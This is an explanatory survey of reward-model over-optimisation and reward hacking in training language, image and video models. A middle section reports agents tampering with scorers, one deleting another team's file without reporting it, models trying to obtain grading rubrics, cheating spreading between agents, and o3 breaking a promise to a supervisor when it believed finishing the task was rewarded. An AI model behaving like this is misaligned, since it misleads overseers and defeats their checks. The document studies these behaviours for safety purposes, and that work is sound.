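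| λ | Good | Useless | Harmful | Expected learned reward | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 79% | 12% | 8% | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 3% | 42% | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 2.95 | −0.95 |

Light training mostly moves probability from the useless answer to the good one, so true utility rises, peaking at about 0.75 when λ is about 1.6. As λ falls further, less probability remains to be moved from the useless answer, while the harmful answer keeps becoming more likely. Training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer relative to the good one by exp(2/λ), which is about 7 at λ = 1, 55 at λ = 0.5 and 3,000 at λ = 0.25. Below a λ of about 0.92, the policy is worse than before training.

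The expected learned reward rises all the way down the table. Lowering λ always shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers, so the expected learned reward would never fall for any other reward or starting policy either. A rising reward curve therefore shows only that the optimiser works. The same optimisation can fill a generated image with artifacts that happen to score well, or produce a plan that gets stuck in a loop like the boat's.

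*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives the general result and calls it Goodhart amplification, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The reward is again αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality and s a feature that raters reward for no good reason. Training then multiplies the probability of getting an answer of quality q by

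exp(αq/λ) · m(q), where m(q) is the average of exp((1 − α)s/λ) over answers of that quality

and rescales. The first factor is the training the developer wanted, and m(q) is the effect of the error. If s varies in the same way among bad answers as among good ones, m(q) is the same for every q and disappears in the rescaling. The error then only weakens the training, as if λ were larger. It does damage when bad answers have more of the spurious feature, even if only a few of them do. Suppose that 1% of bad answers get 3 points from it and all other answers get none. Then m is 1 for good answers, and for bad ones it is 1.2 at λ = 1, 5 at λ = 0.5 and about 1,600 at λ = 0.25. An average of exponentials depends almost entirely on its largest terms when λ is small, so a handful of extreme answers can decide the outcome.

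If the learned reward equals true quality, no value of λ can make the policy worse on average than it was at the start.

### The over-optimisation curves

Real language models behave in much the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement. Asking people about every version of a policy would have cost too much, so the study used a large "gold" reward model instead. This model labelled the preference pairs used to train smaller proxy reward models, and it scored the policies optimised against those proxies. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then fell.

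The researchers fitted simple curves to the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain was

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

Here a is how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b is how quickly the errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own values of a and b. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had later and higher peaks.

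The formulas for these curves are now mainly of historical interest, since the constants are specific to one set of models and the gold standard was itself a reward model. The shape of the curves has held up better. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and its relatives also get worse as they move far from the starting policy, often before they have gone through the data once, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The loss can keep falling after the answers have started to deteriorate, so developers can't rely on it to detect the problem.

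The peak gold reward also depends on the training method. On one benchmark, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports a peak of 1.20 for PPO, 1.27 for GRPO and 1.43 for the paper's own method, discussed below.

### Staying near the start

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to increase λ, but the right value depends on the size of an error nobody has found yet. In the three-answer example, a λ of 1.6 is best when the harmful answer scores 3. If it scored 10, the same λ would bring true utility down to −0.57. A larger λ also holds back every change, good or bad, and Wang and colleagues object that such limits suppress valuable improvements without fixing the faulty objective.

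Early stopping ends training while the policy is still close to where it started. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their experiments, in that it did not improve the gold reward a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. To stop at the right moment, the developer needs an independent measure of true utility, which usually means paying for new human ratings. The same stopping point also applies to every kind of request, although true utility may start to decline much sooner for, say, medical questions than for poems.

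A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the reward model only to choose among the policy's samples. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* favours this where it is practical, partly because the developer can later change the scoring rule without retraining the policy. In the example, choosing the best of four samples gives an expected learned reward of 1.07, about the same as training with λ = 1, but a true utility of 0.91, which is higher than training achieves with any λ. This is because selection uses only the order of the scores, so the harmful answer can become at most four times as likely, whether it scores 3 or 300.

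This protection works only against rare errors. With 100 samples, the harmful answer appears in 63% of batches and is selected whenever it does, so true utility falls to −0.27. The developer also pays to generate all the discarded answers each time someone asks a question.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is meant to correct the score itself, whereas the first group of methods limits how far the policy moves. The developer trains several reward models, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and combines their scores. Suppose three models give the same scores to the good and useless answers but score the harmful one 3, 0 and −1. The harmful answer's average of 0.67 and minimum of −1 are both below the good answer's score of 1, and true utility would stay above 0.98 even at λ = 0.25.

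An ensemble helps only if its models make different mistakes. If all three score the harmful answer at 3, the ensemble changes nothing and true utility is still −0.95. Members trained on the same labels will share whatever bias the labels contain. If raters usually prefer long, vague answers to short, correct ones, every member will score the long, vague answers higher, and the lack of disagreement will look like confidence.

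Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with language models. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, than when they differed only in the final fine-tuning. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made some of the same errors. Separate pretraining also takes a lot of compute. Training members on labels from different groups of raters may add variety with less compute, and it at least stops one group's habits from reaching every member.

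### Pessimism and robust regret

Pessimistic methods lower an answer's score when that score is uncertain, for example by subtracting a multiple of the spread between the ensemble members' scores. This discourages the policy from producing kinds of answers on which the reward model has little data. It also discourages unusual answers that are better, and it doesn't help when the reward model gives a wrong score with low estimated uncertainty.

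Distributionally robust optimisation is a stricter version. The developer sets a budget δ for how wrong the learned scores may be, treats every reward within that budget as plausible, and picks the policy with the best worst-case value. Wang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong standard. They would minimise worst-case regret, the amount by which the policy falls short of the best policy for the same plausible reward:

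minimise over π: max over plausible s of [ highest s − average s under π ]

A policy can have a poor worst case simply because every policy would do badly under that reward. Regret doesn't count this against it.

To compare the rules on the three answers, suppose there is no KL penalty and the learned scores of 1, 0 and 3 may be wrong by 4 points in total, which matches the actual error. The table shows what each rule chooses and how well it does if the answer scored 3 is actually harmful, or if the score is right and the answer is excellent.

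| Rule | Chance of the answer scored 1 | Chance of the answer scored 3 | True utility if the 3 is wrong | True utility if the 3 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 0% | 100% | −1 | 3 |
| Best worst-case value | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 25% | 75% | −0.5 | 2.5 |

(Some other divisions have the same worst-case value as the one in the middle row.) The regret rule hedges less because it still relies on the learned ranking. This helps when the top-ranked answer usually belongs there, but hurts in cases like this one, where the error is at the top of the ranking.

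A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues apply the idea by adding a bonus to GRPO's reward. The bonus makes the policy spread its probability more widely over high-scoring answers, and the budget adjusts to how far the policy has drifted. The gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method but at 0.79 with standard robust optimisation, which did worse than plain PPO. Too much caution can therefore do more harm than the over-optimisation it prevents. The method needs little extra computation, but someone still has to set the budget. Both figures are peaks measured by a held-out reward model, so they don't show whether people would like the answers or how a developer would know when to stop.

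### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

The usual first test of a reward model is its accuracy on preference pairs kept out of training. If we draw pairs of different answers from the starting policy and label them without error, the flawed reward model in the three-answer example ranks 95% of them correctly, because only 5% contain the harmful answer. Its accuracy falls to 56% on pairs drawn from the policy trained with λ = 1, and to 6% on pairs from the policy trained with λ = 0.5.

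The reward model is the same in all these measurements, but training has moved the policy towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A developer should therefore keep measuring accuracy on new pairs from the current policy, and treat high accuracy on the original data as a minimum requirement. Held-out labels also come from the same raters as the training labels, so if those raters favour long answers, a reward model that gives long answers higher scores will do better on the test.

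Public benchmarks partly avoid that problem by using pairs in which the better answer is known. The best known for text is RewardBench. In most of its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Its scores were a good guide to a reward model's usefulness for best-of-n sampling. They were less reliable for PPO, where a high-scoring reward model could give poor results if it came from a different model family than the policy. That fits the example above, because training depends on how the reward model scores the answers this particular policy produces, and no fixed set of answers can cover all of those. Sound and mixed modalities have their own benchmarks.

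### Finding out what the reward model responds to

A more direct test is to edit an answer and see how its score changes. The developer can pad the answer with empty sentences, add a warning, flatter the user, or replace one true fact with a false one in the same style. The padding should lower the score slightly and the false fact should lower it a lot. If 500 characters of padding raise the score by 0.6 and correcting a false fact raises it by 0.4, padding gives the policy more reward and is also much easier to learn. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle in a benchmark that includes answers with subtle errors and pairs in which the style favoured the incorrect answer. On those pairs, the leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly below chance.

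Edits test only for faults that someone has thought of. A developer can look for others by sampling many answers to the same request from the starting policy, sorting them by score and reading the ones at the top. An answer that the policy gives 1% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 samples, and if its score is badly inflated, it will be first in the list. This takes a few minutes of reading per request and can reveal the error before training enlarges it.

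### Training a fresh policy

Developers often train a reward model and a policy together, collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. The policy can look fine even if the reward model never learned the task as a whole, because at each stage the reward model only had to help improve the current policy. It may have lost the ability to score the behaviour of a policy with little training, or never have been trained on such behaviour.

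McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, propose freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. In their experiments on small grid tasks and simulated robot movement, some rewards that had produced a good policy the first time failed to produce another. How badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and the trajectories it was trained on.

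Whether training helps can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a new policy in the three-answer example begins with 61% good answers, 29% useless ones and 10% harmful ones. Training with the same reward and λ = 1 lowers its true utility from 0.51 to −0.09, whereas it slightly improved the original policy. Testing a reward model by training a new policy takes a whole extra training run, so it is most worthwhile when the developer plans to reuse the reward model, for instance on next year's language model or a different robot. A pass is still weak evidence if the new policy starts out much like the old one and explores the same behaviour.

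### New human ratings during training

Even with these tests, developers still need people to judge the policy's current answers. At regular intervals, measured by distance from the starting policy, raters can compare answers from the newest version with answers from an earlier one, without knowing which is which. If the learned reward rises but the win rate does not, the developer should stop training, or collect new labels and refit the reward model. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 50% to 45% requires about 780 comparisons, while a collapse like the one between λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 would show up in a few dozen.

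Raters need to see the evidence that shows whether an output is good, such as sources, test results or later outcomes. First impressions were misleading for both the shopping chatbots and the GPT-4o update. If the same hurried raters who labelled the training data also judge the checkpoints, they will probably approve of the habits their labels taught the model. A smaller number of careful ratings, made with that evidence, is a better use of the money.

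### How often the newest models cheat

Despite these precautions, released models still take shortcuts, though the rate varies widely between them. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

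| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models are from Gray Swan's own page. Those for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from the news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). With 25 scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the gap between 1% and 60% is too large to be luck. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the low rates more credible.

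A low rate of reward hacking on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 earlier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a coding test, including through elaborate efforts to get the grading rubric.

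How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions and on what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no shared record to copy from, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Developers who test agents one at a time may therefore badly underestimate how often a team of them will cheat. When developers detect a cheat,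 they should remove it from the shared record as well as reject it.

### When a model pursues the grader's approval

A model may learn a shortcut as a narrow habit, such as marking difficult software tests as "skip", without representing anything about who checks the result. But training on rewards could also teach it a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, where the grader is whatever scores the output, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this general strategy reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

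The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbook pages. In one copy's documents the grader rewards some feature f, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is

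grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other authority prefers it

If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Using two opposed copies rules out the simpler explanation that reading about a feature makes a model use it more. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models can recognise such a statement as a test and act accordingly.

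They applied this to successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it later needed to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

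| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

With about 300 runs behind each figure, the change between the early and late versions is far too large to be chance. The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents, so the documents did not cause the 87%. They changed the other figure, because believing that honesty was rewarded made the model honest. This is encouraging if the grader does reward honesty, though it would be worrying if the model stayed honest only as long as it held that belief.

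There is good evidence that the gap measures what it should. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes training three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the user, one the grader and one the company's leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This also suggests that rewarding a model for cheating in training may make it more reward-seeking in general.

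The evidence about ordinary training is narrower. It comes from one run of one model, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The gap measures how much more the grader influences a model than another authority does, so it doesn't show what share of the model's behaviour is reward-seeking.

The finding makes the tests described above less reliable, because a model that changes its behaviour when it is being graded may do well in all of them. Reading the model's reasoning reveals only some of this behaviour. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Penalising the bad behaviour may not help, since the model may learn only that graders reward honesty in that setting. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend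 looking for reward-seeking in versions saved during training as well as after release. Their method requires access to the model's weights and two extra rounds of fine-tuning for each belief, so for most closed models only the developer can run it.

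## Training image and video models on feedback

Developers train image and video models on feedback in broadly the same way as language models. But PPO, GRPO and DPO all use the probability of an answer, and most image models can't calculate the probability of a finished picture. Image prompts also rarely have a right answer that a program could check, so the reward depends heavily on which pictures people like.

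Most of these models are diffusion or flow models. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real pictures, from a slight grain to complete static, and teach a neural network to remove a little of it. The trained model then starts from pure noise and removes it over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. A flow model learns from straight-line mixtures of a picture and noise:

mixture at time t = (1 − t) · picture + t · noise

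The network predicts the velocity, which is the direction from the picture to the noise. Following it backwards from t = 1 to t = 0 turns noise into a picture. Either way, the network learns only single steps, while people judge the finished picture, so each training method has to turn that judgment into a training signal for the individual steps.

### Passing a score back to the denoising steps

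Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat denoising as a planning problem with many steps, like the boat race. The state is the prompt and the current noisy picture, the action is a slightly cleaner picture, and the only reward comes at the end. Although the probability of the whole picture is out of reach, each step draws from a bell curve around the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to calculate. Their method, DDPO, changes the network in the direction

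Σ ∇ log p(next picture | current picture, prompt) · reward

where the sum runs over the steps and ∇ is the change that makes a step more probable. Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 0.40 for one pixel and the random draw gives 0.45. If the finished picture scores above average, training moves the prediction towards 0.45, and if it scores below average, away from it. A single nudge like this is mostly luck, but over thousands of pictures the helpful ones add up. The method needs only the score and not the formula behind it, so Black and colleagues could use rewards as different as the size of the image file and a prediction of how people would rate the picture.

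A flow model has no randomness after the initial noise, so there are no alternatives to try during training. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a random nudge at every step and corrects the velocity so that the overall distribution of noisy pictures stays the same. GRPO can then compare a group of pictures made from the same prompt. DanceGRPO adds randomness in the same way, according to *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025). GRPO gives every step of a picture the same advantage, so training reinforces a step that ruined a hand if the picture still scores well.

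Liu and colleagues had the most success with rewards that a program can check. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so drawing three apples instead of four earns 0.75. Training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at writing requested text from 59% to 92%. When they trained on PickScore, a model of human preferences, without a KL penalty, the images stayed good but became very similar. With a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached the same reward without making the images worse or less varied. The penalty therefore did more than in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments on language models, where it acted much like early stopping.

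Another family of methods uses the reward model's gradient. A picture consists of continuous numbers and a reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score. ReFL, introduced with the reward model ImageReward, and DRaFT send this information back through the denoising steps, so training can follow the direction of improvement instead of searching for it through random changes. These methods don't work with a reward that has no usable gradient, such as a file size or a count of objects.

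Such precise information also makes the reward's errors easier to exploit. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier researchers who suspected that gradient methods cause more reward hacking for this reason, and note that DRaFT's developers sometimes saw their models lose variety. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained a video model on the gradient of a reward model whose input is the compressed data from which the video is made. Without a constraint to keep the model near its starting point, its videos began to blur at about step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

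Diffusion-DPO adapts DPO to stored pairs of pictures, using the denoising error in place of each picture's probability, which it can't calculate. It adds noise to both pictures and trains the network to reduce its denoising error, relative to its frozen starting version, more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. As with text, training needs no new samples, but the model gets no feedback on its current mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beat a flow version of DPO by a large margin, even when the DPO version also sampled new pictures during training.

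Policy gradients seem the best default when a program can check what matters, such as counts or spelling. Gradients through the reward suit a developer who trusts the reward model and watches training closely. Direct preference training suits a developer with good stored comparisons and little computing power.

### What image reward models learn from raters

Black and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks. ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS), with its successors HPSv2 and HPSv3, learned from comparisons. PickScore's raters, for example, chose between pictures made from the same prompt. As with text, the label doesn't show why a rater preferred one picture. The reason could be its match to the prompt, its beauty or a visible defect in the other one.

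In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often reward models, including their own model of the same name, agreed with human choices in four datasets.

| Reward model | ImageReward's data | PickScore's data | HPDv2 (HPSv2's data) | HPDv3 (HPSv3's data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 57% | 57% | 77% | 60% |
| ImageReward | 65% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| PickScore | 62% | 71% | 80% | 66% |
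| HPS | 61% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| HPSv2 | 66% | 64% | 83% | 65% |
| HPSv3 | 67% | 65% | 85% | 77% |
| DiT-Reward | 67% | 67% | 86% | 78% |

PickScore is the best model on its own data, and HPSv3 is far ahead of the older models on its own data, so a high score partly reflects training on similar raters and pictures. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, yet it beats ImageReward on HPDv2. Much of what people reward in HPDv2 must therefore be visible in the image alone.

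A reward for matching the prompt has the opposite weakness. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model using only CLIP scores as the reward, which measure how well a picture fits a text. After 400 steps the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

Ba and colleagues also argue that prompts differ in the highest score a good picture can reach, and that the usual loss doesn't account for this because it subtracts every reward from the same constant. The constant doesn't affect training, because it drops out of the gradient. But training does keep pushing the score up after a picture is as good as it can be, and by then exploiting the reward may be the only way to raise it. Their method instead moves each picture's scores towards those of the best pictures for the same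 prompt. Human evaluators preferred its pictures nearly 80% of the time.

### Artifacts under every reward

Hong and colleagues studied what each kind of reward does to a model. They trained Janus-Pro, which produces a picture token by token as a language model produces text, for about 3,000 steps on one of four rewards:

- HPS, for beauty and human preference
- Grounding DINO, a program that detects whether the requested objects are present
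- ORM, a model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt
- HPS and the object detector together

They tracked eight scores during training. Each reward mainly improved its own kind of score. Training on the detector or ORM made pictures match the prompt better but lowered their scores for beauty and human preference. Training on HPS did the reverse, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. PickScore and two broader measures showed no consistent rise under any reward. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

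HPS led to pictures with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the other two single rewards led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. All four also produced artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that people had judged free of artifacts and one that had them. They checked which picture each reward model scored higher.

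| Reward model | Artifact-free picture higher | Tie | Picture with artifacts higher | Accuracy (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

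Random guessing would give between 87 and 115 correct answers 95% of the time, so HPS did no better than chance and the aesthetic predictor slightly favoured the damaged pictures. The detector and ORM were usually right when their scores for the two pictures differed, but the scores differed in only about a quarter of the pairs, and a tie provides no training signal for avoiding the artifact.

These results also weaken Liu and colleagues' conclusion that Flow-GRPO caused very little reward hacking. They checked for it with four automatic scores, which could have missed defects such as bent rackets. The scores included the aesthetic predictor and a quality model called DeQA, which was right on 51% of Hong and colleagues' pairs.

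ArtifactReward, the researchers' own checker, is an existing vision-language model (one that takes in both pictures and text) given a carefully worded question. The researchers first asked it whether the picture had unrealistic artifacts. A program then showed a language model the cases the checker got wrong, had it rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best on about 200 example pictures. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate styles. The score is the probability that the model answers "no". With so few examples, the 80% may not hold for very different pictures.

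The researchers then repeated the training with the checker as an additional reward. The table gives results for the larger version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores the pictures.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with checker | Beauty | Beauty with checker | Match to prompt | Match with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | | 0.55 | | 0.43 | |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
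| Object detector | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| HPS and detector | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Without the checker, training on HPS or the detector made the pictures less realistic than before. Adding the checker raised realism under every reward but usually made the pictures somewhat less beautiful, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. It hardly improved how well they matched the prompt. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, every reward improved realism even without the checker, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. A weaker model probably gains more from a crude reward and is harmed less by it.

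### The same labels with a different reward model

Image reward models usually start from networks trained to relate pictures to text, but DiT-Reward starts from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Yang and colleagues add a little noise to the picture, because the generator is designed for noisy input, and train a small network to turn the generator's internal signals into a score. They used the same mix of preference data as HPSv3, so comparing the two is a good test of how much depends on the reward model and how much on the labels.

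Researchers trained an image generator with Flow-GRPO, using DiT-Reward and HPSv3 as rewards in separate runs. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored its pictures for 2,048 prompts. GPT-5's scores averaged 7.41 out of 10 over the run with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 for the generator before this training. By GPT-5's scores, training on HPSv3 therefore made the pictures slightly worse. Gemini's scores averaged 7.02 with DiT-Reward and 6.61 with HPSv3, both above the 6.53 it gave the generator before this training.

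DiT-Reward's own score kept rising after both judges' scores had peaked. By about step 1,020, reward hacking was visible in both runs: faces and objects turned stiffly to the front, invented details accumulated, and the pictures became more alike. HPSv3 also increased saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours, stray faces and pictures that followed the prompt less closely. Since the labels were the same, these differences must come from the reward models. Combining the two in an ensemble might cancel some of the colour errors, but not the faults they share.

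### Arena's recipe of votes, questions and vetoes

Arena, a company whose website lets users compare AI models without knowing which is which, published a more elaborate method in October 2026. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a preference reward on about 5 million of the site's votes. Training the reward on more votes improved the final image model, with diminishing returns. The model beat its starting version 54% of the time with a reward trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 and 64% with the full set.

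Those figures already include rubrics, which here are lists of yes-or-no questions about each picture. A language model wrote an average of 18 questions per prompt about what the picture should contain, and a vision-language model answers them during training. If the picture has no mandala, the answer to whether the mandala is symmetrical is automatically "no". Another list covers things that shouldn't be there, such as objects nobody requested. It applies only to prompts that leave no room for invention, because someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may welcome flowers they didn't request.

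Detectors for known hacks work as a veto on positive preference scores. The recipe first rescales each reward to show how far a picture is above or below average. If a picture scores +1.5 on preference and +0.4 on the questions, its total is 1.9. If a detector finds garbled text in it, the preference score drops to 0 and the total to 0.4. A negative preference score stays as it is, and a picture that passes gets no bonus, so the model can't gain reward just by satisfying the detector. Adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward in the ordinary way gave a win rate of 53%, compared with 63% for the veto.

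The table shows how often FLUX.2-dev, a large open image model, beat its untrained version after each kind of training, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

| Reward | With Arena's preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 51% | 46% |
| Preference and content questions | 59% | 58% |
| The same, plus questions about unwanted additions | 64% | 58% |
| The same, plus hack detectors | 63% | 57% |
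| Average of the last two models' weights | 66% | 63% |

The content questions alone gave only 37%, because the pictures lost detail. Blind votes on Arena's site confirmed the overall gain. The final model rated 69 points above the untrained one, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram 4, a stronger model, gained about 20 points from a version of the recipe without detectors. That corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and is not far outside the margin of error. The votes used to train the reward came from the same site as the votes used to test it, so the result may somewhat overstate the recipe's benefit. The similar pattern with PickScore suggests that this overlap doesn't fully explain the gain.

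### Whether rubrics remove the problem or move it

Each part of Arena's recipe fixed one fault and encouraged another. Training on preference alone made the model leave out things the user had asked for. Adding the content questions fixed this, but encouraged the model to insert extra objects that made a "yes" answer more likely. For example, when a prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The questions about unwanted additions discouraged this, but applying them to every prompt also led the model to replace harmless backgrounds with flat white.

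The detectors were based on a review of 205 failures of the best model so far, which showed garbled text and a drift towards photographs even when the user had asked for a drawn style. Training with the detectors gave more wins for clean text and for following the prompt, but the overall win rate didn't rise. The model trained without detectors clearly lost to the untrained version on 204 of 1,000 prompts, and the model trained with them clearly lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups, so adding the detectors fixed many failures but introduced others.

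Text models show the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that beat its starting version when judges applied the rubric but lost when similar judges compared the answers without the rubric. More accurate grading reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the model could meet the rubric's criteria while getting worse at things the rubric left out, such as concision.

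Rubrics can still beat a single preference score. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo et al., 2026) learned a rubric from only 256 preference pairs. A vision-language model proposed criteria that might explain people's choices, and a statistical method kept the few that predicted those choices best and gave each a weight. On MMRB2, a benchmark from outside the training data, the rubric predicted people's choices 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3, which gives a single score. On HPSv3's own data, the rubric was right 64% of the time, compared with 74% for HPSv3.

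The learned criteria also gave better results than HPSv3 in training. On short prompts from one benchmark, training on HPSv3 lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 61.0 to 58.8, while the criteria raised it to 62.7. Given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the HPSv3-trained model added a person who wasn't in the prompt. When 30 people chose among the outputs of four models, they picked the one trained on the criteria 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, though the test had only 20 prompts.

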